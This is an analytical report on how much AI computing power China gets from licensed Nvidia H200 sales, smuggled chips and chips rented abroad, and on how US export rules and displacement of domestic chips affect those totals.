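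There was no report by 3 December that shipments had resumed. Huang, who had returned as chief executive in late November, was still defending licensed sales to China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee questioned him on 3 December and wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, to appear on 17 December. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not. Future sales may therefore depend less on Nvidia's existing licences than on what Congress and the two governments decide.

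### How many H200s Nvidia sold

Nvidia reported revenue but no number of chips. Dividing the revenue by the reported price gives an estimate:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 H200s

Each H200 counts as one H100e, so these sales would provide at most about 89,000 H100e, or roughly a fifth as much as all earlier legal sales. The number is probably lower, because some of the revenue may have come from complete systems, which include parts besides the chips, and because Nvidia may have raised its price to cover the tariff. A 25% increase would raise the price from $27,000 to about $34,000 a chip, and the same revenue would then correspond to about 71,000 chips.

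A discount for large customers would raise the estimate. At $20,000 a chip, it would be 120,000 chips. "Hopper products" could also include H20s, which are cheaper, so Nvidia might have sold more than 89,000 chips. But an H20 has only 15% of an H200's arithmetic speed and costs much more than 15% of its price, so including H20s would lower the total in H100e.

The estimate covers only Nvidia's sales in the October quarter. In the previous quarter, licensed H200 sales were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Every $1 billion of sales in other quarters would add about 37,000 chips to the estimate. AMD had licences for at least 300,000 chips by May, and any it delivered would also add to the total.

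The reported stockpile in Hong Kong is the strongest reason to doubt the estimate. At $27,000 each, its 600,000 H200s would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kessler's testimony implies that almost all of them must have arrived after mid-July. BIS had licensed 879,000 chips by May, but at least 300,000 were AMD's, leaving at most about 580,000 from Nvidia. A stockpile of 600,000 licensed H200s would therefore have required more licences after May.

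Both figures could still be right. A company normally records a sale when the buyer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia or its partners may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia may also have sold some of them to server makers elsewhere and recorded that revenue under another country. The stockpile may instead be much smaller than reported, since that figure comes from two unnamed people.

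Whether the stockpile is real matters less for the computing power China had in November than for how quickly that power could grow, because chips waiting in Hong Kong for import approval are not yet running models on the mainland. If "several" companies means three to six, then at 10,000 H200s each their total is 30,000 to 60,000, which fits within the estimate of 89,000. But if the stockpile is real and China approved its import, the mainland could gain up to 600,000 H100e without new shipments from Nvidia.

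| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies applied to sell | 3.4 million, Nvidia and AMD | by May 2026 |
| BIS licensed | more than 879,000, Nvidia and AMD | by May 2026 |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 H200s | November 2026 |
| China might approve | fewer than 200,000 H200s | July 2026 |
| Nvidia sold in one quarter | about 89,000 H200s or fewer | to 25 October 2026 |
| Several large companies received | about 10,000 H200s each | by November 2026 |

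### Orders for a weaker card

Chinese companies have also ordered the RTX PRO 5500, an Nvidia card for professional desktop computers that complies with American export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, and orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia expects to make no more than 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027.

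One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they had ordered. A later report put the share at about 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*.

The card's speed in H100e has not been reported, but the export rules imply a maximum. A card with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence, so a card that doesn't need one can provide at most about 0.30 H100e.

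| Share of 6 million orders filled | Cards | Maximum H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60,000 | 18,000 |
| 5% | 300,000 | 91,000 |
| 10% | 600,000 | 182,000 |
| All | 6 million | 1.8 million |

As with the H200, buyers who expected rationing may have inflated these orders. Deliveries at the upper end would still provide about twice the arithmetic speed of the H200s Nvidia sold in the October quarter. The cards would be less useful for training because Nvidia designed them for desktop computers rather than large clusters.

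## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

The United States does not allow Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's most powerful chips, such as the B200 and B300, but the companies still use them by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in data centres abroad. In ChinaTalk's count, smuggling and renting supply slightly more than half of the computing power available to China, so errors in these estimates matter much more than errors in the figures for legal sales.

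Smuggling and renting are both poorly documented. Analysts learn only of the smuggled shipments that investigators or journalists discover. Renting was largely unrestricted until November 2026, but cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers, and none would say. Analysts can also confuse smuggling with renting, because chips that disappear from a Malaysian data centre may have gone to China or to another foreign data centre with a Chinese tenant.

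### What indictments and news reports show

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed public study of smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The study starts with allegations from 2024 and 2025 about diverted or missing chips, taken from American indictments and press investigations. It leaves out attempts known to have failed. The allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that.

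| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |

Prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that was passing them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and most of the front company's orders went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

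The evidence on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The location of the other 50,000 is still unknown, so Epoch AI allows for none, some or all of them having reached China. Megaspeed is now on an American blacklist, and Malaysia has advised its data centres not to host or serve the company, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

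### Allowing for undetected smuggling

To estimate the whole trade, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of the diverted computing power. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The range is 10–80% in the study's main text and 10–60% in a note. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate.

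The study runs a simulation with thousands of random draws, but a calculation with middle values comes close to its result. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others reached China:

(0.75 × 141,000) + (0.5 × 111,000) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The simulation's median for this method is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Changing only that rate in the calculation above gives a total of 190,000 at 80% and 1.5 million at 10%. Large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones, which is a reason to expect a detection rate above 25% and a lower total.

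Epoch AI also estimates the size of the trade from how many chips dealers in China sell. Selling the chips is legal there, so dealers advertise openly. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI follows an earlier study by Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and assumes that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024 and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips for 2024. A few very large dealers would raise that figure, as would buyers who arrange their own imports. The Financial Times reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025.

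This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the one based on diverted chips. The average has a narrower range than either method alone, but this is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Both methods rely heavily on press investigations, so whatever journalists tend to miss could affect both.

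### How the smuggling estimates compare

ChinaTalk puts the total at 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its figure for 2024 (140,000) comes from the CNAS study, and its figure for 2025 (312,000) comes from its own simulation. Epoch AI estimates 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing power, because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

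The two estimates are not independent, because both build on the CNAS study and use the Supermicro case. They are also sensitive to single events. For example, news of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Two senior Biden administration officials put the number of restricted Nvidia chips in China far lower, at closer to 25,000, according to 3DTested. That now looks much too low, because the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say arrived in April and May 2025 alone would have contained about 16,000 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case.

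Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Importers have little reason to hide servers from Chinese customs, which may be why the trade appears in China's records but not in Malaysia's.

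The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and some of the servers may contain no AI chips. It also cannot be added to the alleged cases, because it may include the same chips. But it does not depend on what journalists and prosecutors found, and it makes a total in the hundreds of thousands of H100e more believable. If the total were more than a million, investigators would have found less than about 15% of the trade, by the calculation above.

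Smuggled chips may be less useful than the same chips bought legally. Nvidia does not service them, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

Smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. It may have slowed in 2026, after the authorities disrupted several large operations, but no comparable estimate exists for that year.

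### How much Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) in data centres abroad. It assigned a range to each known project, added an allowance for undiscovered ones and ran a simulation. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle, an American cloud company, provides for ByteDance in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies also rent computing power in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia.

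*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower and an upper limit for the amount China rents. The upper limit starts with the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the chips that leading American AI laboratories use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million. Chinese companies would reach this limit only if they rented all the computing power available to rent. The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from press reports of rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

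*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites IFP estimates that rented chips make up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. ChinaTalk's figures imply a share of 37%.

| Estimate | Rented computing power |
|---|---|
| IFP's 23%, applied to ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China | about 540,000 H100e |
| King, lower limit | 670,000 |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1.03 million |
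| King, upper limit | 9 million |

A figure between half a million and a million H100e fits most of this evidence. The upper half of ChinaTalk's range would require large rentals that no one has reported.

About two-thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of operating data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. These percentages cover all data-centre capacity, including ordinary servers, so they cannot be converted into H100e. ByteDance recently borrowed $29.6 billion, including $18.9 billion from Chinese banks, reportedly for data centres in the region. It was therefore probably planning to rent or build much more there before the rules changed.

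Chinese companies have needed an American licence since November 2023 to buy chips even for a subsidiary in another country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Quartz (2026) reports that some companies may have bought Blackwells through subsidiaries without a licence after May 2025, when the United States stopped enforcing a broader licensing rule. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement still applied. But it let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had already installed, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Nobody has published a count of these chips.

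### Whether rented chips can train models

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied in a comment on the article that latency between China and a foreign data centre does not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

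Latency between China and Malaysia would be a serious problem only if a company split one training run between the two countries. If all the chips in a run are in one building, the results they exchange never cross a border. The developer sends the training data in at the start and copies the finished model out at the end. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 13 hours. Data rules do not prevent training on public text, though they could make it harder to use Chinese customers' conversations to improve a model.

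The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, rents computing power for training and prefers foreign providers. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

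According to Tom's Hardware, companies that rent chips may have to queue, may get fewer than they want and cannot easily customize the systems. But a company that can rent thousands of linked Blackwells has better training hardware than almost anything it can buy in China. Rented chips are therefore probably more important for training than their share of China's H100e implies.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

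The United States began to restrict this access in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. Officials consider each application on its merits.

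Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a TPP of 12 million, for one data centre or several linked ones:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222 B300s

This is a low limit. A group of 760 H100s would need about five months to provide the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024, and leading models now take much more. Garcia Herrero considers the limit low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

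The rule applies to existing data centres too. An operator that begins supplying Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even if it bought its chips for other customers. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Commercial recommendation systems are exempt, so ByteDance could still use foreign chips to choose videos for its users.

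A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. Oracle can therefore still send chips to Johor for most customers without a licence, but it needs one to serve ByteDance there above the threshold. This provision may reduce smuggling as well as renting, since the two largest alleged smuggling cases both involved companies outside China.

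Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips in data centres inside the United States. The rule controls exports and transfers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export. BIS therefore has few ways to stop that company from renting its chips to Chinese customers. The Information has reported that ByteDance rented Nvidia chips from Oracle for use in the United States.

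Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each model needs the same amount of computing and Moonshot could not replace what it lost, this would mean at least half of its computing power is abroad. Moonshot may keep some of its foreign access, because BIS can grant licences.

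Another Chinese laboratory, Z.AI, had hoped to release its GLM-5.5 model by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late, partly because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers, so Z.AI's delay is weaker evidence about computing power than Moonshot's forecast.

### Whether demand moves to another channel

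Chinese companies have switched between sources of computing power before. After the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, they trained more of their models abroad, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Techzine. The newspaper also found that smugglers sold at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China over the next three months. When the United States lifted the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI.

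It is harder to say how much of the lost H20 supply the smuggled chips replaced. By Epoch AI's conversion, $1 billion of smuggled chips provided about 44,000 H100e, close to the 48,000 H100e that Chinese companies had been buying each quarter as H20s. But much of this trade would probably have happened without the restriction, because smugglers were already bringing in about 40,000 H100e a quarter in 2024 and Blackwells were just becoming widely available.

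Smuggling could not quickly replace rented computing power. Smuggling a million H100e would take about two years at the 2025 rate. The chips would cost about $18 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case, and dealers often charge one and a half to two times as much. Buyers would also need space and power in China, which the foreign owner provides when they rent chips abroad.

If China's government allowed them in, the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could replace more than half of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. Domestic chips are a poor substitute when training models, and the best ones are sold out. Companies could still use domestic chips to run finished models and reserve the Nvidia chips they have in China for training, which would partly make up for losing the rented computing power.

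Foreign data centres seem able to find other customers. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, The Business Times reports. Stan (2026) writes in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian operators were trying to rent their chips to American customers instead. Existing Chinese tenants still had most of their 90 days left, so prices could fall further in February. The rule may also change before then. Garcia Herrero expects its future to depend on talks between the two governments before their trade truce ends on 10 January.

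## What foreign chips add to China's total

In early 2026, Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e of computing power, by ChinaTalk's count. Foreign chips provided about two-thirds of that total, and half of the computing power inside China.

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 H100e | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
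| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Total inside China | 1.82 million | not given |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total available | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The overall range is probably too wide. Its lower end is almost exactly the sum of the four estimates' lower limits, and its upper end is the sum of their upper limits. The true total could reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

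The American rule of November 2026 could cut off much of China's rented computing power, so the 1.82 million H100e inside the country is a better base for judging what imports add. Even the Chinese chips in that total depend heavily on foreign suppliers, since many of Huawei's contain logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

### Why estimates of China's share range from 5% to 14%

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). ChinaTalk puts the Chinese total at about 14% of a world stock of nearly the same size, 20 million H100e. The figures differ mainly because Epoch AI counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Adding the omitted chips group by group, using ChinaTalk's figures, closes the gap.

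| What the total includes | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese designers' chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.85 million | 14% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's figure, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk took most of its numbers for these chips from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's smuggling study estimates that smuggled chips provide 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million without rented chips. Its higher smuggling estimate explains nearly all of the difference from ChinaTalk's 1.82 million.

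Epoch AI also finds that China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen over time, and that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the total. Google alone has about 5 million H100e, 1.75 times ChinaTalk's count of what all Chinese companies own and rent.

China's government has published a total of its own. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites an official speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. The comment does not give the number format, which changes the result by a factor of two:

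1,590,000 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.6 million H100e, if officials counted 16-bit speed

1,590,000 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 0.8 million H100e, if they counted 8-bit speed

The 16-bit result falls between ChinaTalk's totals for China with and without smuggled chips. The 8-bit result is lower than ChinaTalk's estimate for domestic chips alone. Officials therefore probably used 16-bit speeds, but their total may include older chips that ChinaTalk does not count, and it may omit smuggled chips that operators do not report.

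### What one more import adds

Importing a chip does not always raise China's total by the full amount of that chip's computing power. The buyer might otherwise have bought a domestic chip or a smuggled one. The net addition is:

Net addition = imports × (1 − displacement − reduction in smuggling)

Displacement is the share of imported computing power that replaces domestic computing power China would otherwise have made and used. The reduction in smuggling is the share that replaces smuggled chips. If importing 1,000 H100e leads China to make 100 H100e less domestically and buy 150 H100e less from smugglers, the net addition is 750 H100e.

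Each H200 counts as one H100e, and Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 H100e. Leaving smuggling aside for now, one million H200s would add:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0) = 1,000,000 H100e, or 114% of Huawei's output

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.25) = 750,000 H100e, or 85% of Huawei's output

Nvidia probably sold at most about 89,000 H200s under license in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The table compares this with larger amounts, including the 200,000 that China's government might approve and the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

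| H200s imported | Addition with no displacement | With 25% displacement | With 50% displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89,000 | 10% of Huawei's output | 8% | 5% |
| 200,000 | 23% | 17% | 11% |
| 600,000 | 68% | 51% | 34% |
| 1 million | 114% | 85% | 57% |

Huawei's output could be as low as 500,000 H100e, in which case the 89,000 chips would add 18% and a million would add 200%. Comparing the chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed hardly changes the results. A million H200s have about 124% of the combined bandwidth of the Huawei chips in Epoch AI's estimate, and 89,000 have 11%.

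These percentages understate how useful H200s are to a developer. If all of Huawei's chips fall as far short of their rated speeds as the 910C did in DeepSeek's test, a million H200s would add computing power equal to about 150% of Huawei's output. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build training systems as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost.

Smuggling matters more than displacement if legal imports are large. Smugglers brought about 480,000 H100e into China in 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If a million legal H200s halved smuggling, it would fall by 240,000 H100e, and the net addition would fall from 114% to 86% of Huawei's output. If they ended smuggling, the net addition would be 59% of Huawei's output.

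Legal imports are unlikely to end smuggling, because smugglers also supply Blackwells, which are more powerful than the H200. The small legal sales of 2026 do not seem to have reduced smuggling much, since in October H200s on the mainland still cost far more than licensed ones.

If the total includes rented chips, the formula needs another term, because a company that owns H200s might rent fewer chips abroad. But after the November rule, imports are more likely to replace rentals that Chinese companies have lost. The 89,000 H200s could replace less than a tenth of the rented computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate.

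### Why displacement is close to zero during a shortage

IFP argues that foreign chips add to China's total as long as domestic chips are in short supply. If Alibaba buys H200s instead of Ascends, Huawei sells those Ascends to the next customer in the queue, and China ends up with both sets of chips. Imports reduce the use of domestic chips only when no customers are left waiting for them. McGuire likewise expects any American chips to add to China's capacity because domestic production is so limited.

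China's unmet demand for chips determines how many it can import before displacement begins. If buyers want another 1.5 million H100e at current prices, the first 1.5 million H200s displace nothing. A million H200s would cause 25% displacement only if unmet demand were as low as 750,000 H100e. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, so even if they ordered twice as many as they wanted, a million imports would displace nothing.

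Companies can also afford both kinds of chip. A million H200s at $27,000 each would cost $27 billion, about a fifth of what Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are on course to invest in 2026.

The first H200s arrived in August 2026, and Huawei and its rivals still raised their prices by September, as this argument predicts. But the imports were too small to have had much effect either way, so the price rises do not show what a million H200s would do.

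Unlimited imports could displace many more domestic chips. In September, Huawei's Ascend 950DT cost about $37,000, but it has only half the 8-bit speed of an H200 and five-sixths of its memory bandwidth. If anyone could buy an H200 for $27,000, Huawei would have to cut the 950DT's price to about $22,500 to offer the same bandwidth per dollar, and to about $14,000 to offer the same speed per dollar. The 950DT's memory alone would cost $16,000 at the grey-market price reported in November, so Huawei might then stop making the chip with smuggled memory. A displacement rate near zero is reasonable for the volumes China has considered, but not for an open market.

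### Whether imports would weaken Chinese chipmakers later

A foreign chip that displaces no Chinese chip this year could still reduce domestic production in later years. If Huawei earns less, it can invest less. Developers who use Nvidia chips do not improve Huawei's software, and a company that builds its systems around Nvidia's tools may not want to switch.

Lost revenue is probably the weakest of these reasons. At Epoch AI's production estimate, Huawei's chips would have sold for about $20 billion at the prices before the 2026 increases and $28 billion at September's, so if imports had prevented the increases for a year, this would have cost Huawei up to about $8 billion. China's government could replace that revenue if it chose to. It has offered its chip industry as much as $70 billion in subsidies, according to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of Chinese commentary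 on the H200.

The suppliers that limit Huawei's output depend little on its AI chips for income. CXMT sells mostly ordinary DRAM, and SMIC has many other customers. Smaller chip designers, such as Moore Threads, have fewer alternatives and would suffer more from lower prices.

Chinese designers might produce 2.3 to 3.2 million H100e in 2027 and 2028 combined. If China imported a million H200s in 2026, it would have less computing power at the end of 2028 than without them only if the imports reduced that output by more than 31% to 43%. For 89,000 H200s, the threshold is 3% to 4%. A lasting loss of customers could do more harm after 2028, when the H200s will be old, but no published estimate covers that period.

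Evidence from an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, supports the same conclusion. Huawei's shipments grew by more than half from 2024 to 2025, even though Nvidia was selling H20s in China until April 2025. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power after H20 sales stopped. The end of imports clearly raised Huawei's market share, but there is little sign that it raised Huawei's output, which depended on stockpiled dies and memory.

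Software is a more serious concern. The government favours H200s for training and domestic chips for inference. This policy protects Huawei's sales, but it means the best developers do less training on Ascends, and training is where Huawei's software most needs improvement.

IFP considers the related objection that if mandates send Ascends mainly to state bodies, Huawei will learn less than it would from DeepSeek's engineers, so a complete ban on American chips might improve Huawei's software faster. IFP replies that China's government had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips and could rent newer ones. It adds that better software would help little if Huawei could not make enough chips.

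That reply is convincing for 2026 but will weaken as memory production grows, because demand for Ascends will then depend more on software. Without H200s, some laboratories would have trained on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips instead of Ascends, so Huawei loses fewer training customers to imports than it would if every H200 buyer had otherwise used Ascends.

Oxford Economics expects China to keep pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not it can buy H200s (*US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push*, 2026). China has sped up its efforts since American restrictions began in 2019, and the government now considers chips important for defence as well as the economy. IFP also does not expect H200 sales to make China cut back. It cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's production of Ascend dies would grow about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026.

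### The debate in China over buying H200s

Chinese commentators have argued about the same trade-off, as Wang and Delach found in state newspapers and other commentary close to the government. Supporters of buying H200s say that China has enough engineers and uses for AI but lacks computing power, so weaker chips slow training. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview in July 2025 acknowledging that the Nvidia chips then available to China could not meet the needs of the largest models.

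Opponents give four reasons for refusing the chips:

- The United States could stop sales again, as it did with the H20 in April 2025.
- Imports could take customers and practical experience away from Chinese chipmakers.
- Foreign chips could contain hidden means of surveillance or remote shutdown, which Nvidia denies.
- Developers who write their programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform would find it expensive to move to Huawei's.

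Two of these objections, lost customers and dependence on CUDA, concern displacement in later years, so they are compatible with a displacement rate near zero in 2026. The American officials and executives who defended the sales wanted China to depend on CUDA. Wang and Delach report that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and White House adviser David Sacks expected the sales to keep Chinese companies reliant on American software.

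Commentary in state media helps explain why the government restricts foreign chips, but it does not show how much domestic production imports would displace. The government's policies reflected both the arguments for restriction and Chinese companies' demand for the chips. The government restricted American chips in critical infrastructure and put domestic AI chips on official procurement lists, but it still allowed some H200s for training.

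These mandates keep displacement low by reserving customers for domestic chips. According to Wang and Delach, the government also considered requiring companies to buy a certain number of domestic chips with every H200 order. Such a quota would help Chinese chipmakers sell their chips if supply were plentiful, but during a shortage it would mainly limit imports. Under a one-for-one quota, for example, a company that could get only 10,000 Ascends could import only 10,000 H200s.

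McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. The United States then offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and China still let in only small numbers. China may have been holding out for Blackwells, but it now seems at least as likely that it wants to protect domestic suppliers over the long term.

### Forecasts made before the sales

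Analysts expected H200s to add much more to China's computing power than they did. In McGuire's scenario from December 2025, Nvidia sends China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 shipments would be about 9% of the computing power he expected Nvidia to produce that year. Even under his high estimate of Huawei's output, China's own factories could not make that much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029.

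If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the three million chips equally, each would get 750,000. By McGuire's comparison, a data centre with one company's share would be almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Three million is more than the roughly two million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered, so displacement could be substantial in this scenario.

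IFP calculated nine scenarios for H200 exports. Unlimited exports would reduce the American advantage over China in computing power produced in 2026 from 21 times to between 1.3 and 4.0 times if Blackwells ran at FP8. If they ran at FP4, the advantage would fall from 49 times to between 2.1 and 6.7 times. IFP's summary gives the lowest ratio as 1.2 instead of 1.3.

The scenarios involve very large purchases. With American output unchanged, China would need more than five times as much new computing power as it would have without imports to bring the ratio down from 21 to 4, and 16 times as much to bring it down to 1.3. IFP assumes that smuggled Blackwells provide some of the increase and that the Chinese government pays up to $15 billion in subsidies. In some scenarios, making H200s for China also leaves Nvidia with less capacity for American customers.

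The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) later estimated the size of that last effect. An H200 uses six stacks of memory, and a B200 uses eight of the same kind. If no more memory is available, each new H200 displaces three-quarters of a B200, which is 1.7 times as much 8-bit computing power as the H200 provides. A ratio of the two countries' computing power can therefore fall by more than China's own gain implies. H200s that Nvidia had already made, including the 700,000 it reportedly had in stock in late 2025, do not displace B200s in this way.

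Another forecast, made before the sales, was that legal H200s would provide about 60% of the computing power China acquired in 2026. Ascends would provide 25%, and smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends would provide the rest. The forecast total was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The H200 share equals 440,000 to 660,000 chips, depending on how many H200s are counted as one B300.

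IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the American rule would permit up to about 890,000 chips. The Institute for Progress puts the limit between 817,000 and one million, nearly all of them H200s.

### Why a million H200s can be four times domestic output or about the same

The Institute for Progress writes that a million chips would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026, which implies domestic output of about 250,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 880,000, which would make the ratio only 1.1.

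IFP does not show its calculation, but its figure probably differs from Epoch AI's because it counts only chips with Chinese HBM. The 910Cs that SemiAnalysis expected China to be able to equip with its own HBM in 2026 would provide about 200,000 to 240,000 H100e, close to the output that IFP's claim implies. Epoch AI's total also includes chips with foreign HBM or slower memory.

| Domestic output counted | H100e in 2026 | A million H200s as a multiple |
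|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI | 121,000 | 8.3 |
| 910Cs with Chinese HBM, SemiAnalysis | 200,000–240,000 | 4.2–5.1 |
| Implied by the Institute for Progress | 250,000 | 4 |
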